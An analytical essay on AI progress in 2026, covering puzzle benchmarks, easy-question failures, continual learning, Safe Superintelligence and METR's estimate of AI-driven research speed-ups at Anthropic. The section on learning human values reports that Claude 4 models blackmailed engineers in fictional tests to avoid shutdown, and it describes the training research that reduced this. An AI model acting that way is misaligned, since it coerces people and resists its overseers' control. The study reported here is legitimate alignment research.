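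Within months the scores changed completely, as ARC Prize's *Results* and the earlier analysis show:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

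GPT-6's jump is partly due to a change in the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the largest version scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, the same limit earlier models had. The same version scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Even 62.7% is far above any score from July.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So after first seeing a new game, it learned from less experience than a typical person did.

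That is strong evidence against a general claim that models cannot handle unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence about how they came to handle them. ARC Prize scores models on unpublished games, so GPT-6 could not have just memorized them, but 25 of the games are public and a company could build thousands of similar ones for practice. Sutskever's suspicion about training tasks applies here too. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, which most jobs lack. ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 a general intelligence. Many cheaper models were still far behind in the autumn, when Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%.

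On 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still named quick mastery of new video games as one of the key differences between people and current AI. This was already out of date for slow puzzle games, but it may hold for commercial video games with fast-moving pictures, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

### Mistakes on easy questions

In the same conversation, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. People in the field call this jagged ability, meaning that a model may do something very few people can and still fail at something nearly everyone can.

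*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the low end of models' abilities with 544 questions, written in groups of four closely related versions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another shows coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with several tries they solved every group at least once. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8%.

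The difference between those figures is smaller than it may seem. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. So the stricter score mostly reflects the same few errors, penalized more heavily. An employer who needs every invoice to be correct would judge the model the same way. Copying the model doesn't help, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

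Kelly and colleagues also included a group of questions only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got the first question wrong and reviewers found the failure shocking. Nobody selected questions because people tend to get them wrong. The exam therefore shows that simple failures persist, but not how often they occur in ordinary use or whether people are more consistent overall.

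Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* had found a far larger gap between people and models on tasks such as counting regions or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The test predates GPT-6. On text, the gap has nearly closed. SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions, lists 83.7% for nine people and 81.9% for Claude Fable, and its makers have crossed out the sentence saying that people beat every model.

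These results do not fit well with the argument from evolution. The models' clearest remaining weakness is in vision, a skill for which Sutskever allowed that evolution had prepared people, so that weakness is poor evidence that people have a better general method of learning. The best evidence for a better method is still the amount of data models need, but it is a better measure of how much training they require than of what they can do once trained.

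### Learning human values

In his conversation with Patel, Sutskever suggested that unreliable generalization might also be why it is hard to align AI systems, that is, to get them to act as their makers intend. He said that a model's ability to learn human values is fragile, as is its ability to pursue them once learned, and asked whether both were examples of unreliable generalization.

Anthropic tested something close to this in 2026. Its earlier Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios resembling the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about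 1% with nearly three times as much training text. Much like Sutskever's first student, the model had become better at the test, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

Very different examples worked better. In these conversations, a user faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, but the model itself is never tempted and has no tools. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Another copy of Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

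Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and gains of this kind persisted through later RL. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents also affect what a model learns from later training, so two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents.

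The advice experiment also bears on teachability, because no simple program can check whether advice about a dilemma is wise. The model learned from explanations and applied them in different kinds of situations, which is roughly what Patel had said people do when they learn from a mentor. But it learned slowly, since three million tokens would take a person about 1,500 hours at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour.

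OpenAI had less success. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misbehaving AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. On those tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Anthropic's gains depend on details that nobody yet understands well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

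## What continual learning is and whether models lack it

Anthropic's experiments changed Claude's behaviour before release. After a company releases a model, the model's weights normally stay fixed until the next version, even when users point out mistakes. Karpathy, Sutskever and Patel all thought this was one of the main differences between current models and a good employee.

Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills and knowledge during use, without losing old ones. Companies have several other ways to make a model take account of something new, which are easy to confuse with continual learning.

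### A correction on Monday

Suppose an AI assistant keeps the books for a small company. On Monday it records a supplier's invoice under the date printed on it. The accountant explains that this supplier bills a month in advance, so the cost belongs in the month of delivery. On Friday two more invoices arrive, one from the same supplier and one from another firm that also bills in advance. A human bookkeeper would probably record both correctly, without forgetting how to do the payroll.

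| Method | What Monday's correction changes | Same supplier on Friday | Other firm on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The prompt, until the conversation ends | Right if the conversation is still open | Right if it is still open and the model sees the connection |
| Saved notes | A text file that the program adds to later prompts | Right if the program loads the note | Right if the note also gives the reason |
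| Retrieval | An archive that the program searches | Right if the search finds Monday's conversation | Probably wrong, since the accountant never named this firm |
| Periodic retraining | Nothing until the next version | Wrong | Wrong |
| Updating the weights in use | The model itself | Right without a reminder | Depends on how well the model generalizes |

In-context learning is real learning, but it lasts only for one conversation, because the next starts from the same weights and an empty prompt. Karpathy told Patel that in-context learning may resemble training on a small scale. He recalled a paper in which a model inferred a line from pairs of numbers that lay on it, apparently by steps much like gradient descent, although its weights never changed.

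If the company instead retrains the model on the accountant's correction, the change lasts, but it takes effect months later and applies to every customer, including those whose suppliers bill on delivery.

A model that updates its weights while in use is learning continually in the strict sense, provided it keeps the skills it already had. But the definition doesn't specify where the learning has to be stored, so a fixed model with a growing file of notes might also qualify if it got better at the job. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats context and weights as two channels for the same process and recommends studying them together. Much of the disagreement between Patel and the laboratories is about how much a model can learn through context.

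### Why companies keep the weights fixed

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights. An update that improves the assistant's handling of one supplier also slightly alters numbers it uses for payroll and French. This does little harm in pre-training, because the data soon returns to other subjects and training on them corrects the weights. When the assistant trains on a long run of invoices, nothing makes those corrections, and it can lose old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since the 1980s.

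Trainers can prevent some forgetting by mixing old material with the new, a technique called replay. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that a model then has to rehearse more and more as its experience grows. A commercial model has also gone through several stages of training, so the trainer would have to preserve its ability to follow instructions as well as its factual knowledge.

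A single correction is poor training material because it is short and narrow, and repeated updates on it can damage the model's general abilities. It may also be wrong, since a user can make a mistake or deliberately teach the model something harmful. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that RL during use was the best of several methods at adapting to changed facts but remained sensitive to noisy rewards.

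*In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies a problem, separate from forgetting, with changing a model's weights after release. By the time a model is in use, it has test results, a report from people who tried to make it misbehave, and perhaps an outside body's approval. These all refer to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, the documents no longer describe the model the customer is using.

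If each customer had a differently trained assistant, keeping millions of these assistants safe would be much harder than storing their weights. Karpathy suggested giving each person a small adapter instead of a whole network, which would reduce the storage needed. The smallest adapter in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments had 3 million parameters, which would take up about 6 megabytes at two bytes each.

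### Why the critics thought models need it

Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning among the reasons nobody could employ an agent like an intern. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he told Patel. He compared the prompt to what a person remembers of the day so far. During sleep, he said, the brain somehow turns part of that into lasting knowledge. Models have no equivalent stage in which they review what happened, generate practice material from it and train on the result.

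Patel asked whether continual learning might develop by itself. If RL rewarded a model for its performance over many sessions, the model might learn to write useful notes or even to retrain itself, just as in-context learning emerged from pre-training. Karpathy was unconvinced, since a model with an empty prompt always starts from the same place. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* now gives some support to Patel's suggestion about notes, reporting that RL with verifiable rewards can improve how agents use saved experience.

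Sutskever built his idea of superintelligence around continual learning. The "superintelligent 15-year-old" he described to Patel would learn each job by trial and error after its release. Patel added that copies could learn different jobs at the same time and pool the results, so that the combined model could do every job in the economy even if no copy improved its own learning method. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely in that case, but he couldn't say how rapid.

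Pooling what thousands of copies had learned would be hard, because one set of weights would have to absorb knowledge of medicine, law and programming without any of it overwriting the rest. This is the forgetting problem on a larger scale. Sutskever's 15-year-old would also be hard to test, because its makers could examine it before release, but customers would use whatever it had become after a year of learning on the job. Sutskever expected any release to be gradual, partly because he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

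In an essay published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site on 2 December 2025, Patel took the companies' spending on training models to use office tools as a sign that no human-like learner was close. He reasoned that people don't have to practice in advance on every program they might one day use.

That inference is weak. A company that expects human-like learners in three years still has to compete this year, and a skill can pay for itself long before it becomes obsolete. The spending shows that the companies didn't have such a learner at the time, but it is weak evidence about when they expected one.

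The essay's better argument comes from a dinner where Patel met a biologist. Part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody would pay to build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, and most jobs contain a hundred such tasks a day. He concludes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build these programmes for them.

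In the macrophage case, the model has to learn the distinction from a few slides (sample efficiency) and still retain it next week. Patel's other main example, robotics, is almost entirely about sample efficiency. People learn to operate existing robots by remote control with little practice, yet companies were sending staff into a thousand homes to record how to pick up dishes. A perfect memory would help the bookkeeping assistant, which picked up the correction on Monday but did not retain it, but not a robot that needs data from a thousand homes to learn one task.

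Patel expected continual learning to develop gradually rather than through a single breakthrough. He compared it to in-context learning, which impressed people in GPT-3 and was still improving years later. He predicted that labs would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be progress but fall well short of human-level learning. He doubted that the first company to release it would keep a lasting lead, because rivals would quickly figure out how it worked.

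### Comparing storage in weights and in context

In the Karpathy interview, Patel offered a calculation only as a possible explanation of why models seem most intelligent when working something out in a conversation. People often cite it as evidence that models learn much better from a prompt than from training.

Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 comes from dividing the size of its weights, about 1.1 trillion bits, by the roughly 15 trillion tokens of its training text. When the same model reads a token in a prompt, it saves a set of numbers for later tokens to consult, known as the key-value cache. The model has 80 layers, and each saves two lists of 1,024 numbers at two bytes per number:

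80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes

That is 35 million times as much storage per token. Karpathy partly agreed that this mattered. He called what a model knows from training a "hazy recollection" of the internet and compared the prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book from memory gives a roughly correct answer, but it does much better when the chapter is in the prompt.

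The figure of 35 million doesn't measure learning, though. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. The rest of the 320 kilobytes holds intermediate results that the model could recalculate at any time from the text and its weights. If we count only information about the text, the prompt's advantage is at most about 250 to 1, or about 40 to 1 using Ord's estimate that a typical token carries 3 bits.

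The low figure of 0.07 bits also doesn't mean that pre-training works badly, since a model can forget most of the text without much harm while retaining what comes up often. The model also relies on what it learned in pre-training to make sense of the prompt. The cache doesn't provide lasting learning, because the program discards all 320 kilobytes per token when the conversation ends.

The calculation does show that long prompts take a lot of memory. A million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes in this model, more than twice as much as its weights. Newer designs store less per token, but the total still grows with the length of the prompt.

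### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the main reply in an interview with Patel on 13 February 2026. He said models might not need to learn on the job as people do, but he did not claim that they did.

Amodei thought that training and in-context learning might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large number of AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners. Pre-training and RL give a model far broader knowledge than any person has, so it starts a job with much less to learn. It can use in-context learning for the rest. He described this as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than human learning on the job, but pointed out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. If training and in-context learning weren't enough, he expected them to get most of the way there and to earn trillions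 of dollars.

This answers Sutskever as well as Patel. Sutskever's premise was that people depend on continual learning because they know so little. Models know a great deal, so the comparison with people doesn't show that models depend on it as much.

Amodei cited programming as evidence. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and he said the model's lack of a year's experience at the company was not a top complaint. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei replied that this supported his point, because a new employee may need six months to understand the code, while the model had read the code in its prompt.

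Patel and Amodei disagreed more sharply about Patel's video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Patel's view came from working on small AI tools for his own productions, which he said in the June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site had probably taken him more than a hundred hours. He told Amodei that models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, but that he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei imagined a system that would look through Patel's earlier interviews and the history of edits, read the audience's comments and question his staff. He guessed, at about even odds, that this would be possible within one to three years, and was at least 95% confident that it would be within ten.

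The amount of text is not the obstacle. At Patel's own rate of 2,000 words an hour, an editor who works 40 hours a week reads and hears about 2 million words in six months, or somewhat under 3 million tokens. In the interview, Patel put the same period at 10 or 100 million tokens, which would be too much for words alone but not for someone who watches video all day. He also noted that prompts had hardly grown longer in about two years and that models got worse when prompts were very long. Amodei called longer prompts an engineering problem and suggested that models do badly with them partly because companies train on shorter ones.

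The harder question is whether everything an employee learns can be put into words. The accountant's rule fits in one sentence, so saving it as a note works as well as changing the model's weights. A video editor's sense of which pause to cut may be impossible to write down fully, and a model that has read every past edit still has to infer it again each time. Amodei argued from jobs like the accountant's, and Patel from jobs like the editor's. In November 2026, Patel still said that GPT-6 could not be his video editor. The earliest date in Amodei's guess was February 2027.

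Amodei added that Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Patel also asked why companies built so many RL tasks if models would soon learn for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, answered that RL clearly works and learning during use doesn't. Even if it did, he wondered what would happen when a new model replaced the old one every two months. Whatever the old model had learned in its weights would be lost or need transferring, whereas a text file can be given directly to the new model.

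### Updating a small part of the model

Lin and colleagues, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to add knowledge to a model by changing very few of its weights. They took a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers, and replaced one part of the twelfth layer with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches, each finding the 32 slots whose keys match best, and mixes their values, so most of the table isn't used for any one token.

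The researchers found that updating every slot the model used still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They needed the slots that were specific to the new fact. For this they borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score of a slot = share of lookups in this batch × log[ / (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

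The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary text. Suppose two slots each account for 0.5% of the lookups for a new fact. The first also appears in 999 of the background batches, so the logarithm in its score is about 0.001. The second appears in only four, so its logarithm is about 5.3. The second slot therefore scores about 5,000 times as high, and training changes it while leaving the first unchanged.

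In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each in 64 different wordings, and updated only 500 slots at a time. The researchers then measured how much worse it had become at answering a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions:

| Training method | Drop on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Updating all the weights | 89% |
| Training a small adapter (LoRA) | 71% |
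| Updating selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned at least as many of the new facts with the selected slots as with the other methods. In a second experiment, it read 1,824 Wikipedia passages to answer 100 questions. All three methods did about equally well on the questions, but the selected slots again caused much less forgetting. Part of the advantage came from a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), but the selected slots still did better when all three methods used the same optimizer.

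The adapter result is a problem for Karpathy's suggestion of one adapter per person. An adapter is small, but it affects everything the model does, so it can disturb unrelated skills. Choosing the right weights to change seems to matter more than changing only a few.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been pre-trained, so a company might not have to train a new model from scratch. It also found little forgetting, whereas updating all the weights badly damaged performance on school maths problems. But both papers mostly test whether models learn facts. A model trained this way might recall on Friday that the first supplier bills in advance. Neither paper tests whether it could work out what to do with the second firm's invoice, or learn a new trade.

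### Learning while reading

In test-time training, a model keeps training while someone uses it. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) applies this to long documents. As the model reads, it predicts each next token, as in pre-training, and updates some of its weights to reduce the error. This compresses the text into the weights, so the model doesn't have to keep every earlier token available. The researchers also used the original training to find starting weights from which the model learns well this way.

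The method takes the same time per token however long the text is. With 128,000 tokens of text, it was 2.7 times as fast as ordinary attention, and its predictions were slightly better. But it is meant for reading one long text efficiently. To help the accountant, somebody would also have to keep Monday's weights until Friday, which would bring back the problems of forgetting and testing.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical redesign. The Google researchers compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness but cannot form new long-term memories. In a standard model, attention responds to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The researchers' model, Hope, has memory layers that update at many rates between these two extremes. The fast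 layers adapt quickly but soon forget, and the slow ones retain knowledge longer. If a fast layer loses something, the model can partly recover it from the others. The researchers tested Hope on tasks that included learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. They described the results as promising and presented the designs as proofs of concept.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same sequence of tasks. The methods included improved prompts, imitation, RL and ways of compressing context, one of them a form of test-time training. Compression saved computing power but added little to a model's ability to learn new tasks, which weakens the case for treating it as a route to continual learning. RL adapted best when facts changed, so it may be part of the solution even though critics considered it very wasteful.

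### What deployed systems do in late 2026

Commercial models in 2026 still have fixed weights between versions. As of early December, no leading laboratory appears to have offered a general-purpose model that changes its weights in response to what a customer tells it. Assistants remember things through text that a program saves outside the model and puts back into the prompt, and developers improve the model itself by releasing new versions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. Retraining this often keeps a model's general skills current, but it doesn't teach the model the rules of a particular company that uses it.

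Notes can also store lessons from past tasks. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan and Taylor, 2026) gave models an external memory that turned each completed task into short rules in plain language. In one version of the experiment, the system was told only whether it had succeeded, and in another it received corrections like the accountant's. When the tasks were repeated, success rates rose in both versions but stayed flat without the memory. The memory helped both Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

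Each model also did better with rules the other had written than with no memory. This is evidence for Mowshowitz's point, since such notes can survive a change of model. Tablan and Taylor work for a company that sells memory for AI agents, and their tasks recurred, which is when notes help most. Still, the experiment makes it hard to maintain that a model with fixed weights cannot improve at a job. It does not weaken Patel's argument as it applies to skills that nobody can write down as rules.

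### Safe Superintelligence in 2026

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), would be the obvious place to look for the learner he described. On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership with SSI and an investment in it. SSI would get access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems and increase its computing power about tenfold. Nvidia called the investment substantial but gave no figure. *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* (2026) attributes the widely quoted sum of about $5 billion to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg.

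Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), Nvidia had seen some of this secret research before investing. By then SSI had raised more than $7 billion but released no notable model or research paper. Nvidia's decision to invest is some evidence that the work is serious, though Nvidia also sells the hardware SSI will run it on.

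A month later, reports spread that SSI was about to release a model that learns during use. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, traced their origins. In early August, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it. The same day, the commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he called unverified rumours that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

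None of the three had said that SSI had built a model that updates its own weights. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), published the next day in the Israeli newspaper Globes, made that connection, citing unnamed experts. The article also quoted an unnamed researcher in Toronto who had tried a model from an unidentified company and found that it knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years. A very long prompt or a good search of old documents could give the same impression.

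The date Baker gave passed, and SSI appears to have released no model by early December. Its work may show that Sutskever's idea of a learner is right, but so far outsiders have only his description and his investors' confidence as evidence.

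## Whether progress now depends on new ideas, and whether AI can find them

Sutskever told Patel that Safe Superintelligence was "squarely an 'age of research' company". He said the first age of research ran from roughly 2012 to 2020, when researchers tried one thing after another and followed up whatever looked interesting. From about 2020 to 2025, after GPT-3 and the scaling laws, companies concentrated on scaling up one recipe. He thought a second age of research was now beginning, this time with big computers.

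Sutskever gave several reasons. The supply of text is finite, so pre-training can't keep growing as it did. Computers are already so large that another hundredfold increase would not transform everything. And past breakthroughs needed little computing power, so a company may not need the largest computers to make the next one. He also said that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" because everyone had started doing the same thing, which left the world with more companies than ideas.

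Patel and Han's comparison of old and new text collections showed that companies can still get more out of a finite supply of text. Sutskever himself mentioned talk that Google had found a way to get more out of pre-training. He gave no evidence for his view of a hundredfold increase, which was in effect a prediction that the next such step would matter less than the earlier ones. An increase of about that size separated each early GPT generation from the last.

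The division into periods is also too neat. Chinchilla, GRPO and o1 all introduced new ideas about how to train models during the age of scaling. Patel pointed out that computers kept growing during the first age of research. Sutskever conceded that it can be unclear whether a better training method counts as scaling or just as a better use of resources. His periods make more sense as a description of where companies put their money and attention, since a bigger training run is much easier to budget for than a discovery.

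### How much computing power an idea needs

Sutskever's best evidence is a list of famous inventions developed on few GPUs. He helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and he said its creators used two GPUs. He said researchers used between 8 and 64 for the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He estimated that 64 GPUs of that time equal about two of today's. By that conversion, the 200,000 GPUs on which xAI trained Grok 4 had about 100,000 times the computing power of the largest transformer experiment.

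The list includes only successes. Researchers also spend computing power on designs that fail, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are. Patel said that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that researchers adopted it because it kept working as they trained larger and larger versions. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer.

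Sutskever replied that SSI had more computing power for research than its funding suggested, because its rivals had to spend much of their money on serving customers and divided the rest among many projects. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever still thought SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others that its approach was right, though he accepted that building the best possible system takes much more.

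In July 2026, SSI arranged for about ten times as much computing power through Nvidia. A promising idea had increased the company's demand for it, whether because Sutskever found that an idea has to be shown to work at scale, as Patel expected, or because he had first succeeded with small experiments, as his own account would predict.

### Patel's case for automated research

The most important reply is that AI systems might have most of the flaws the critics describe, such as learning inefficiently, generalizing poorly and forgetting what users tell them, and still be good enough at AI research to find the methods they lack. In that case a shortage of ideas would not hold progress back for long.

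Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, and he still thought so when he made the case for automated research in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). His argument starts from the fact that AI research has measurable targets. A laboratory can test whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or produces a smarter model. In a later conversation, Patel gave the example of a model's loss on text held back from training, which directly measures progress in pre-training. He also suggested tests that don't depend on any particular method, such as how many open mathematical problems a system can solve, or how fast a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

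Patel next argued that models excel at well-defined problems with measurable targets. His example is mathematics, where they went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Ord had objected in an essay that there was very little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel largely accepted this but thought it mattered less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so settling a long list of conjectures is only part of their work. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and in Patel's view they have made about fifteen years of progress without much new theory.

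A learning method developed for one purpose often works for others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same approach later proved useful in other fields.

Patel also used the transformer to argue that important discoveries can come from combining existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas had told him that somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across long stretches of text. Patel thinks models are unusually good at making such connections because they are trained on many fields and are persistent. The example is persuasive, but such examples are easy to construct in hindsight, and many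 capable people knew the same facts for two years without combining them.

The last step in Patel's argument concerns training methods. A method such as RL with verifiable rewards can work in many fields, but each model improves mostly on the tasks it was trained on, as Ord and Millidge thought. A company with a general method may therefore still need separate training material for every field.

Sutskever had raised two other difficulties a year earlier. When Patel asked what a million copies of Sutskever could achieve, he expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. He thought models from different companies were so alike because they had all learned from the same data. He also said that a researcher needs a strong belief about how AI should work, because a bug may make an experiment contradict a correct idea. An automated researcher that dropped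 every idea with a poor first result would miss some good ones. Value functions for language models may be an example, since they gave poor results for a long time and then did better after researchers redesigned them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Patel's argument would be mostly speculation if AI were not already speeding up AI research. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it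 used mostly for data analysis.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
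| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year, at 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would be a measurement error.

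Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change in released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same.) That argument is hard to defend once unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

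METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" there.

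Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

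Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Because METR was working from Anthropic's data, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it makes a large mistake in METR's arithmetic unlikely.

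### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic had published another measure in September. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

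By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it with full autonomy.

The change over six months is striking, even if the exact percentage is doubtful because Claude was rating Claude. The share of work Claude leads is also a poor guide to how important that work is, and it doesn't directly measure speed. Suppose every task used to take the same time. If the 26% that Claude now leads took people no time and the other tasks took as long as before, staff would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from work that Claude and people share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside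 frontier labs* includes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

OpenAI's numbers mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. Patel reports that the top tenth of users went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This is nearly three doublings in three months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI also ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, rightly objects that this counts running time rather than discoveries.

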